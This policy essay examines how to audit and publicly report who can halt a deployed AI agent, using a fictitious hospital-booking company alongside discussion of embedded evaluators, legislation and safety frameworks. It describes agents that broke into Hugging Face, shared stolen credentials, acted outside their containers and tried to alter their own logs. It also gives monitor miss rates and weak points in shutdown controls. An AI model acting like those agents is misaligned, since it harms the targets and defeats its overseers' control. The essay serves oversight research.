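Suppose the hospital that books its operations through Birch's agent insists on an audit before renewing its contract. Birch has publicly promised that the on-call engineer can shut the agent down within five minutes, and has given the regulator an emergency number. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud server and calls a model on a supplier's servers.

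### An audit of Birch in seven steps

1. **List every place where somebody can halt the agent.** Birch's manual lists only its shutdown page. The auditor also reads a month of records of the outside addresses the program contacted and a year of invoices, since somebody has to pay for the agent's server and its model. She finds five more places: the cloud console, where staff can delete the server; Birch's account with the model supplier; the key to the hospital's booking system, which the hospital can revoke; and the cloud host's and the supplier's own controls.

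2. **Work out who can use each one from the live permissions.** The on-call roster for the shutdown page has four engineers on it. The auditor exports the permissions herself, because a list that Birch prepared would show only what Birch believes. Seven logins can stop the agent: three of the engineers, two administrators, a program that restarts the server every Sunday, and the former contractor. The fourth engineer, who joined in the spring and covers Friday nights, never received permission. Policy-analysis software can do much of this step.

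3. **Look for stale credentials and shared dependencies.** The contractor last used the login fourteen months ago. The shutdown page, the cloud console and the supplier account all require staff to sign in through the same login service, which shares a network connection with the agent. If the agent floods that connection with requests, nobody at Birch can log in to stop it.

4. **Match each person with access to a written authority.** The on-call manual lets engineers stop the agent, but only after the operations director approves, and the director has no deputy. No document covers the administrators. The hospital's contract lets it revoke the booking key whenever it likes, which comes as news to the hospital's booking office.

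5. **Call the emergency contacts unannounced.** Birch's management has agreed to the calls but doesn't know when they will come. All four engineers pick up within two minutes. The director calls back after forty. The regulator's emergency number rings in an office no one uses. One round of calls finds only gross failures, so the auditor recommends regular drills.

6. **Watch one stop on a test system.** The auditor picks the engineer and checks that the test system uses the same logins as the live one. The engineer stops the test agent in under four minutes, with the director standing by to approve. The auditor keeps watching, and two bookings that the agent had already sent still go through.

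7. **Sign a statement with a scope and an expiry date.** By then Birch has cancelled the contractor's login, given the fourth engineer permission and redirected the emergency number. The login service will take longer to fix, so the statement has to mention it.

A shared login service is a fault that is easy to overlook until it causes trouble. In October 2021, an error cut Facebook's data centers off from the internet, and the outage also broke many of the internal tools its engineers needed to fix it.

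The auditor's public statement could be quite short:

> On March 3, Birch's staff, its cloud host, its model supplier and the hospital could each halt the agent or its bookings. We found nobody else who could. Birch's engineers need a director's approval, which took forty minutes when we tested it. If an incident disabled Birch's login service, only the other three parties could act. We did not examine which employees of the host or the supplier have access. This statement expires on June 3, or earlier if Birch changes who has access.

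The expiry date matters because permissions change whenever people join, leave or swap jobs. Suppose Birch changes its permissions once every two months on average, at random times. The chance that nothing has changed after t months is e<sup>−t/2</sup>, which is 61% after one month, 22% after three and 0.2% after a year. With a yearly audit, the hospital would rely on an outdated list most of the time. Birch could instead have software repeat the second step after every change, and pay the auditor to return for the steps that need a person.

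### What the public documents left out

Before the audit, outsiders knew about Birch's promise, its two public shutdowns and the existence of an emergency number. The table compares this with what the auditor found.

| Finding | What outsiders could read | How the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|
| A former contractor could stop the agent | Nothing | Live permissions and the end date of the contract |
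| The Friday-night engineer couldn't stop it | A promise that the on-call engineer could | Live permissions compared with the roster |
| Birch's own three routes would fail together | Nothing | The sign-in settings for each route |
| Engineers had to ask the director first | Nothing | The on-call manual |
| The emergency number rang in an empty office | The number, if they were the regulator | A telephone call |

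The regulator could have made the last discovery without Birch's help, but the others required inside access. Birch's five-minute promise was false every Friday night and doubtful on other nights if the director was asleep. Public shutdowns on weekday afternoons would never have revealed either problem.

An audit would still miss a second copy of the agent that somebody was running on a private account. The auditor also depends on Birch's staff for the manuals and contracts, and they could withhold some. So if she finds nobody else who can reach the stop mechanism, she still can't rule out that somebody can, but her finding is far stronger evidence than anything the hospital could establish alone.

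Birch can keep her full report confidential, because the hospital needs only the short statement.

### METR's access at Anthropic

No large AI developer appears to have published an audit of this kind. But Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators would be well placed to carry one out.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". The outsiders would check, among other things, that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic promised to start without waiting for the others, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

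Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

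Stop access isn't among the subjects Anthropic has announced. A check on "safety practices and commitments" could include it if Anthropic made a commitment about shutdown, for example that a named team can withdraw a model within an hour. Even without such a commitment, six people who can chat with the engineers could learn a lot about the evening Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos. They might have trouble with the second step of the audit, though. A company's risk-assessment team doesn't necessarily have access to the login permissions for its production servers, so METR may not either.

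An audit at Anthropic would also miss the copies of Claude that other organizations operate. For example, Anthropic has no access to the military's servers, so the auditors it invites don't either. Auditing who can stop Claude there would require an invitation from the Department of War or its contractors.

Companies' control over what auditors can publish has varied during 2026. Participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later examined Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it neither blocked it nor redacted anything. The review relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it wasn't much of a test of inside access.

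Anthropic used its redaction rights much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. For this assessment it could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

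METR has also publicly disagreed with its host. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An audit of stop access would probably survive redaction better than METR's November assessment did, because the hospital can use the statement about Birch without seeing the logins, while readers of METR's assessment need the evidence to judge a difficult estimate. A company with a broad right to redact could still remove an embarrassing number, such as the forty minutes it took to reach the director. METR's right to disclose that a redaction affected its findings would then be very important.

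### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Who will see the results |
|---|---|---|
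| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring | The public |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behavior such as deception | The public, for released models; a board committee, for everything |

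None of these descriptions covers who can stop a model. Apollo and METR come closest, because they will examine whether OpenAI would notice a model misbehaving. But OpenAI's monitoring tool detected the agents on June 27, and the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. An assessor who tested only the monitor might have given it a good mark. The fourth step of the Birch audit could have led an auditor to ask who was supposed to decide whether to stop the run, and on what grounds.

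The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI would also make it difficult to audit who can reach a stop mechanism. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, records from past tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the visiting staff, decides on any request for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

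Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that nobody could stop such a model at night, that finding might reach only OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report.

Auditors may also face limits on reporting what employees tell them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer told Apollo that everyone on her team calls the director before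 stopping anything, whatever the manual allows, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before it could tell anyone outside.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it and isn't on a pre-approved list. It also reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In an audit of stop access, those messages would show how engineers had handled past alarms, including the ones nobody acted on.

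OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz is glad that the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but he thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right to me. A company has legitimate reasons to keep assessors from reading most of its Slack messages, but it shouldn't call this employee-like access.

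OpenAI had already faced criticism over an earlier audit, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to Altman about it. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' operation. He asked why, whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything they requested, and whether they had received unrestricted logs for the whole period. He wanted answers by September 24, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply.

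Auditors need more than a week of data to find out who could have stopped the agents, because the data has to cover both the decision of June 27 and the break-in that began on July 11. A week may be enough to study how the agents behaved during the attack.

### Audits under public rules

The President and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. As Perez describes it, each company should have four layers of oversight: its ordinary internal controls, a team of its own staff, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord has no provision on stopping an AI system. It is voluntary, though the President called it "morally binding", and it suggests that turning the four layers into law might make sense over time.

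The four layers would suit an audit of stop access well. At Birch, the internal controls would include the permissions, and the internal team would rerun the list after each change. The outside auditor would make the night calls, and the board committee would ask why the director has no deputy. But a company could set up all four layers without using any of them to check who can stop its models. Perez mentions no rules in the accord on what an auditor may publish or a company may redact.

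Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six House members from both parties proposed a bill in July that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. Reuters doesn't say whether the bill covers stop access, redaction or publication. A security audit normally examines who holds which credentials, so one that covered the company's systems as well as its models might find a login like the contractor's. It would be less likely to find that the Friday-night engineer lacked a login, because security auditors mostly look for people with too much access.

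The AI Kill Switch Act would require an audit only after a company has carried out a stop order. An accredited auditor could check the same controls before any such order if Congress passed both bills and the Commerce Department put shutdown permissions on the auditors' list.

From 2027 to 2030, a Connecticut state department may approve up to five independent organizations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Developers can decline to take part, and the state can't use the results in its own enforcement.

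Article 92 of the EU AI Act already allows evaluations that don't depend on an invitation. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may then evaluate the model, and the Commission can request access to it. Panel members can carry out the evaluation only if the Commission appoints them, and they can't compel access themselves.

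Article 92 doesn't single out stop access either, as far as Perez's account shows. But the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act treats the loss of people's ability to shut down a model as a systemic risk, so an AI Office investigator could reasonably argue that assessing this risk means finding out who can shut the model down. Access to the model, however, lets an evaluator study its behavior, which doesn't reveal whose login controls the server. The investigator would also need the operator's permissions and manuals.

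Perez doesn't mention a right for the company to redact an evaluation or a duty for the Commission to publish one. Article 78 protects confidential information, so the public might learn only that an evaluation had taken place, or might not learn even that.

National authorities can obtain a high-risk system's technical documentation with a reasoned request. This documentation has to assess the human-oversight measures the system needs, and it might explain how the stop button works. But the provider has to write it before the system goes on the market, so it can't show who is on call at a particular hospital two years later.

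### Auditors who need an invitation

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Outsiders who test a finished model just before its release can't examine those procedures and controls. The argument is especially strong for stop access, because most of what the auditor found at Birch was in permissions and manuals, and questioning the agent would not have revealed it.

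Companies can also give auditors inside access faster than legislatures can pass laws. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei proposed the arrangement. The House bill was nearly three months old by then.

Critics reply that an invited auditor is a weak check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only such authority over Anthropic as the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants conducting an audit.

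Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The laptops and desks are similar, but a bank examiner works for the government, and a bank that dislikes the findings can't end the examination. Apollo Research, which benefits from such invitations, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

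I think auditors' friendships with a company and dependence on it are less of a problem for an audit of stop access than for most of METR's work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't usually make standardized safety claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or falsify. Judging whether a model's risk is low therefore takes a lot of discretion, and a sympathetic evaluator might favor the company without noticing. By contrast, a stranger can check the claim that "the on-call engineer can stop the agent within five minutes", for example by seeing whether the engineer on call on a Friday night can log in. An auditor who misreported the result would risk being found out in the next emergency.

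The company's consent has more effect on what gets audited. Birch agreed to the audit because it wanted to keep the hospital's business, and large customers elsewhere could make the same demand. A company with no such customer, or with something to hide, can leave stop access out of the auditor's scope, so even an honest report may not cover it.

**A right to the evidence.** Perez would give outsiders legal rights that don't depend on an invitation. He begins with deployers, the companies that use an AI system, since they often see problems before the provider does. He proposes three changes to European law:

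- Deployers could see how the provider had tested and validated the system they use.
- They would report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time. At present they have to tell the provider first.
- Credible evidence from a deployer that a system may need stopping would oblige the authority to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period.

The larger step would be to give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models, testing protocols and the developer's safety arguments, to contest the findings, and to get answers from the supervising authority. Access would depend on the evaluator's role and the sensitivity of the material, but a company couldn't avoid scrutiny just by labeling material sensitive.

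These rights mainly concern evidence about whether a system should be stopped. Evaluators would learn less about who could stop it, because Perez's list doesn't mention live permissions, on-call manuals or emergency contacts. These would be simple to add, and his proposed interruption plan already has to bind every party whose cooperation is needed to stop the system. An evaluator with access to both the plan and the permissions could compare them, as Birch's auditor did with the roster. Perez leaves open whether compulsory certification would be feasible and how the public should oversee the evaluators.

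Even before any such law exists, Transluce could ask OpenAI for a list of everyone who can currently shut down one of the models it is studying. Transluce has promised to report publicly what access it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI declined, so the public would find out whether OpenAI had shared the list.

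## What operators disclose and what reporting duties could add

OpenAI has already volunteered a small part of such a list. Its technical report of August 26, 2026, published after the Hugging Face incident, identifies the teams that are supposed to stop a misbehaving model and gives the time they have to decide.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

The procedure is for models in training, in tests and in internal use. It works roughly like this:

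1. Monitoring software reads a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) along with its actions, and looks for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security.
2. If the software finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within thirty minutes. The most severe alerts page them day or night.
3. Staff who receive a page may end the experiment.
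4. If they can't conclusively establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step is an improvement because it now favors stopping when there is doubt. The new rule might have changed OpenAI's decision on June 27 not to stop the run, since the alert that day wasn't false. But the rule applies to alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, and that alert came from a tool that watches network traffic. In August, OpenAI was still working out which security signals would require staff to escalate.

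OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to answer the page. CyberScoop reported that unresolved alerts "will automatically pause the work", but the technical report only describes what staff are expected to do. Unlike an automatic pause, one that depends on staff requires someone who is awake and has the right login. OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations when nobody responds.

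OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's eventual goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Control would then move to the people who set the rules beforehand, as it does with rockets that destroy themselves. Anyone who can switch off the monitor would also have control, and might be tempted to switch it off to save computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20%, although the company has made the monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs.

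Part of this automation may already exist. On November 18, OpenAI described its safeguards from research to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that research jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can make a job stop producing output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

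The 35 seconds cover only the final step. If notifying staff and checking the alert each took the full thirty minutes, the whole process would last just over an hour, and the final step would be about 1% of it. A company that wanted to stop its models sooner would save more time by speeding up the two earlier steps.

The technical report mentions several outside parties, but none of them can trigger or order a stop. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised OpenAI, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behavior. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the software the agents had exploited. OpenAI also plans to clarify who on its own teams may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve restarting it. The next company in Hugging Face's position would know that OpenAI has people on call, but not how to reach them.

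### What Congress asked for

On August 10, Representative Casar (2026) and 28 other members of Congress sent a letter asking when OpenAI could have halted the agents. They also requested the incident logs and set a deadline of August 24. None of the letter's 23 questions was about whether anyone outside the company could have stopped the agents.

OpenAI replied a week late, almost certainly on August 31. The follow-up letter that the Office of Rep. Casar released on September 2 refers to OpenAI's "August 31st response", although The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), citing Casar's office, dates the reply to September 2.

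In the letter, OpenAI told lawmakers that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), but it didn't include the logs. Casar called the response insufficient and listed unanswered questions, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorization. He also asked whether the company had informed law enforcement or any government agency about the incident, since the reply named none. His list omits the questions about halting the agents, perhaps because the technical report had given a timeline.

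OpenAI had some reason not to publish the logs in full, because the agents had been sharing stolen credentials and attacks that worked on other companies' software. It could still have offered Congress an edited or confidential version. But even complete logs would mostly have recorded what the agents did, and perhaps when staff intervened. They probably wouldn't have shown who else could have intervened, so even with every log it requested, Congress might not have learned who could stop the next run.

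METR and Redwood Research saw some of the records. Casar described six days of supervised access to material from June 26 to July 13, a longer period than the single week Senator Blumenthal mentioned in his letter a week later. The longer period includes the June 27 decision but not the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

Anthropic received a similar request about its own security incidents and also withheld its logs, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar complained that the company hadn't addressed how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized container. He gave both companies until September 15 to reply properly.

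In a later letter, Blumenthal (2026) asked when the safety committee of OpenAI's board had learned of the breaches. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to ask OpenAI to keep its pause on model development until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had decided on the pause itself, so it could also end it.

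### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Most leading developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When these frameworks discuss halting, they usually mean pausing a model's development or withholding its release rather than stopping a model that is already running.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, whose common components include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights and safeguards at deployment. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, addresses the possibility that future models might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down. These passages cover when to pause and models that resist shutdown, but an outsider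 can't tell from them who has the login access to stop a model at night.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has main headings on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. It also has detailed provisions on redactions and external review, but none of its headings concerns stopping a running model. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework, so the company could add a section on this without waiting for a law.

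Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of OpenAI's two frameworks, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. This process suits planned decisions, such as whether to release a model next month, better than urgent ones, such as whether to stop an agent overnight. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

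OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice, comes closer to the subject. It treats the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" as part of a systemic risk called loss of control. Its section on incidents describes teams that investigate and contain problems, and lists ways OpenAI might learn of them, including support tickets, reporting forms, and calls from regulators or the press. Outsiders can therefore report a problem, but the section doesn't identify who can halt a model in response.

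Independent scoring could draw attention to gaps like this. For the research organization SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyze and treat risks and govern the process. Shutdown could come up under treatment or governance, but a framework can describe an excellent committee even if nobody is on call to stop the system. An index of stop access would need to record, for each party that might need a stop, how many minutes it would take to get one.

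Companies also publish figures about their monitors, but these don't show who can trigger a stop. Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behavior, stall a risky action and alert staff, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In tests reported with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the monitoring caught half of the malicious behavior. Of forty simulated attacks, each tried ten times, it caught eight every time, twelve sometimes and twenty never. If a stop depends on the monitor detecting a problem, it can't happen when the monitor misses one.

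Salesforce's MuleSoft gives more detail about the controls in its "Agent Kill Switch" product. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A customer could use those four levels to start a list of where it can stop its own agents and who can do so at each level.

### Reports that follow an incident

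Some companies already have legal duties to report AI incidents. The table covers the main rules for the most capable models. California's S.B. 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026.

| Rule | What sets off a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone, or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police |
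| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours after determining that it happened | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, art. 55, with deadlines from the voluntary code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

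Illinois has passed a bill requiring companies to report critical safety failures within 72 hours and to have an outside auditor review their security safeguards every year, according to CPO Magazine.

These duties can miss serious events. The Next Web points out that the EU's rules may not cover the July break-in, because OpenAI never put the model behind most of it on the market. In California, the agents' attempts to alter their own logs could arguably count as deceiving the developer, but they may not have raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to require a report.

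A larger problem for an observer interested in access is that these rules usually require a report only after someone has been hurt or nearly hurt. Suppose the only engineer who can shut down a company's model resigns. Nobody can then stop the model, but none of these rules requires the company to tell anyone, because no incident has happened. Nor do they require a report when a former contractor keeps a working login for fourteen months without using it.

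The reports may also remain secret. California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. The EU's AI Office doesn't disclose whether anyone has used its reporting system, according to The Next Web. TensorFeed, a website about AI, notes that California is also setting up a way for the public to report incidents, which would let outsiders submit information without receiving any.

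California has two reporting duties that apply even without an incident. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also publish any material change to their safety framework within thirty days, with a justification. The framework does not currently have to list who can stop a model. If it did, the second duty would require developers to publish changes to that list. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year. According to the article, OpenAI must also update the framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, but neither condition covers an engineer's resignation.

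### A standing report on stop access

It would be better for operators to file a standing report before anything goes wrong and update it whenever access changes. No law described here requires this. The seven-item format below is original to this section, although most of the items have precedents. The right-hand column shows what an outsider could already fill in about OpenAI's research runs from the company's reports and frameworks.

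| Item | Where the idea comes from | OpenAI's published answer |
|---|---|---|
| Places to halt | Perez's proposed duty to maintain a way to stop an agentic system at every such place | Experiments and evaluation runs |
| Holders, by role | CSET's "intervention owners" | Safety, security and research staff who receive a page |
| Legal authority | Perez's separate treatment of authority and technical ability | Paged staff may end an experiment; the company promises clearer rules |
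| Time to act | California's two-minute limit for driverless taxis | Thirty minutes to check an alert, then up to 35 seconds to stop output |
| Last drill | Constructed, from the testing rules for rockets and trading systems | None in the August plan |
| Emergency contact | California's plans for police and firefighters dealing with driverless taxis | Support tickets and reporting forms |
| Notice of changes | Constructed | Framework updates, but no notice of changes in access |

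OpenAI has therefore published useful answers to the first four items for one kind of activity. It has published almost nothing on the last three, which would help an outsider most in an emergency. Answering them wouldn't require new technology.

Each party would report on the places it controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, proposes a similar division for security, under which governments would require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. For the wholesaler's agent, the wholesaler would list its tool keys and the model supplier would list its servers, so neither would have to guess about the other. A regulator could combine the reports to see whether anyone was available to stop the agent at two in the morning.

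### Birch files a report

Here is a fictitious standing report for Birch's hospital-booking agent, three months after the audit. Birch now lets its on-call engineers stop the agent without asking the operations director, but it hasn't yet replaced the shared login service. The report has a public summary, and a confidential annex for the regulator and the hospital.

| Item | Public summary | Confidential annex |
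|---|---|---|
| Places to halt | Birch's shutdown page, the agent's server, the model account and the hospital's booking key | Which to try first; the first three share a login service |
| Holders, by role | On-call engineer, two administrators, a program that restarts the server on Sundays, cloud host, model supplier and hospital | Duty telephone numbers and backups for each role |
| Legal authority | The on-call engineer may stop the agent without approval. The hospital may revoke its key at any time. The regulator may ask for a stop but not order one | The on-call manual and the relevant contract clauses |
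| Time to act | Birch: ten minutes at any hour. Hospital: fifteen minutes when the booking office is open | The cloud host took fifty minutes on a Sunday |
| Last drill | May 14, unannounced, at night, on a decoy agent; stopped in seven minutes | A timed record of each step |
| Emergency contact | The regulator and the hospital have a 24-hour number | The number, and how callers prove who they are |
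| Changes | May 20: one engineer left and Birch removed the login | The permissions before and after |

The hospital could use this straight away. It would see that its booking office can't help outside office hours, and it might give the key to the night manager as well.

When the contractor's work for Birch ended, nobody altered any permissions, so a duty to report changes in permissions would have produced no notice. The duty should therefore also apply when somebody with access leaves or changes jobs, and Birch should export the live permissions each time instead of editing its old list. The next export would have shown a login belonging to a firm that no longer worked for Birch. An auditor would have to check whether Birch exported everything.

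The reporting deadline also affects how often the published report is out of date. Suppose Birch's access still changes about once every two months, and Birch always reports at the deadline. If it has thirty days, as California allows for changes to a framework, the report will be out of date about 39% of the time. If it has one day, the figure falls below 2%. Birch would send about six notices a year, which shouldn't be much of a burden if software prepares them. A company with thousands of staff would need to report changes to roles and teams rather than individual staff moves, or the regulator would receive too many trivial notices.

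### Would the report help attackers?

Some of this would help a criminal who wanted to shut down the hospital's bookings. Someone who knew the engineers' names could send one of them a fake login page or offer her a bribe. If the criminal knew that three routes share a login service, they could attack that service first and lock out everyone at Birch.

That information is in the annex, though. The public summary reveals only that Birch has an on-call engineer, a cloud host and a model supplier, which the criminal could probably have guessed. Companies already disclose similar facts about more valuable secrets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the controls on its unreleased models' weights, but that list doesn't identify whose approval a thief would need to forge.

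Splitting a document this way is also common. The same framework serves as the public summary of the safety and security framework that the EU's code of practice requires. European trading venues split their suspension policies similarly.

The split between public and private disclosure is hardest to manage when there is a fault to report. If nobody at Birch can stop the agent on Friday nights, announcing this tells an attacker when to strike, but leaving it out falsely reassures the public. Birch could tell the hospital and the regulator at once, then publish the fault once it is fixed, or after thirty days if it isn't. Security researchers do much the same with software flaws, and OpenAI privately told JFrog in July about the flaw its agents had found. The thirty-day limit would be partly meant to put pressure on Birch.

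A regulator that collected annexes from hundreds of companies would become a target. The annexes should therefore contain no passwords or keys, which aren't needed to make a telephone call. A thief would learn about weak points and could pester the engineers with false calls, but couldn't stop a system without also getting past the identity check or stealing a login. The regulator could reduce the damage further by leaving the most sensitive annexes with the companies and inspecting them there. It would then need its own copy of the emergency numbers, in case it couldn't reach the companies' copies during an outage.

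The risk that staff will be pressured is a good reason to list roles instead of names. Threats and bribes are harder to aim at "the on-call engineer" than at a particular person, especially if the job rotates. Listing roles gives little protection at a company with only one engineer, because everyone knows who the role refers to. Such a company should probably find a second engineer for other reasons too.

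Named contacts also go out of date. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. By the end of October, OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees, who wrote to the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). If a standing report had named him as the contact, an outsider might have called someone who no longer worked there. A duty telephone would have passed to a colleague, and a change notice could have warned METR that its contact had left.

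Their letter also describes pressure from the employer, which confidentiality can't prevent. Korbak and his colleagues argue that their dismissals have made former coworkers afraid to speak, and that unclear rules leave employees guessing about what is allowed. An engineer worried about her job may hesitate to stop a profitable system even if she has the login. Stating her authority clearly in the standing report might help, because she could point to a document in which the company had told its regulator that she was allowed to stop the system. Birch could add a promise not to punish anyone for stopping the agent in good faith, and the regulator could include some ambiguous alarms in its drills to find out whether the engineers rely on that promise.
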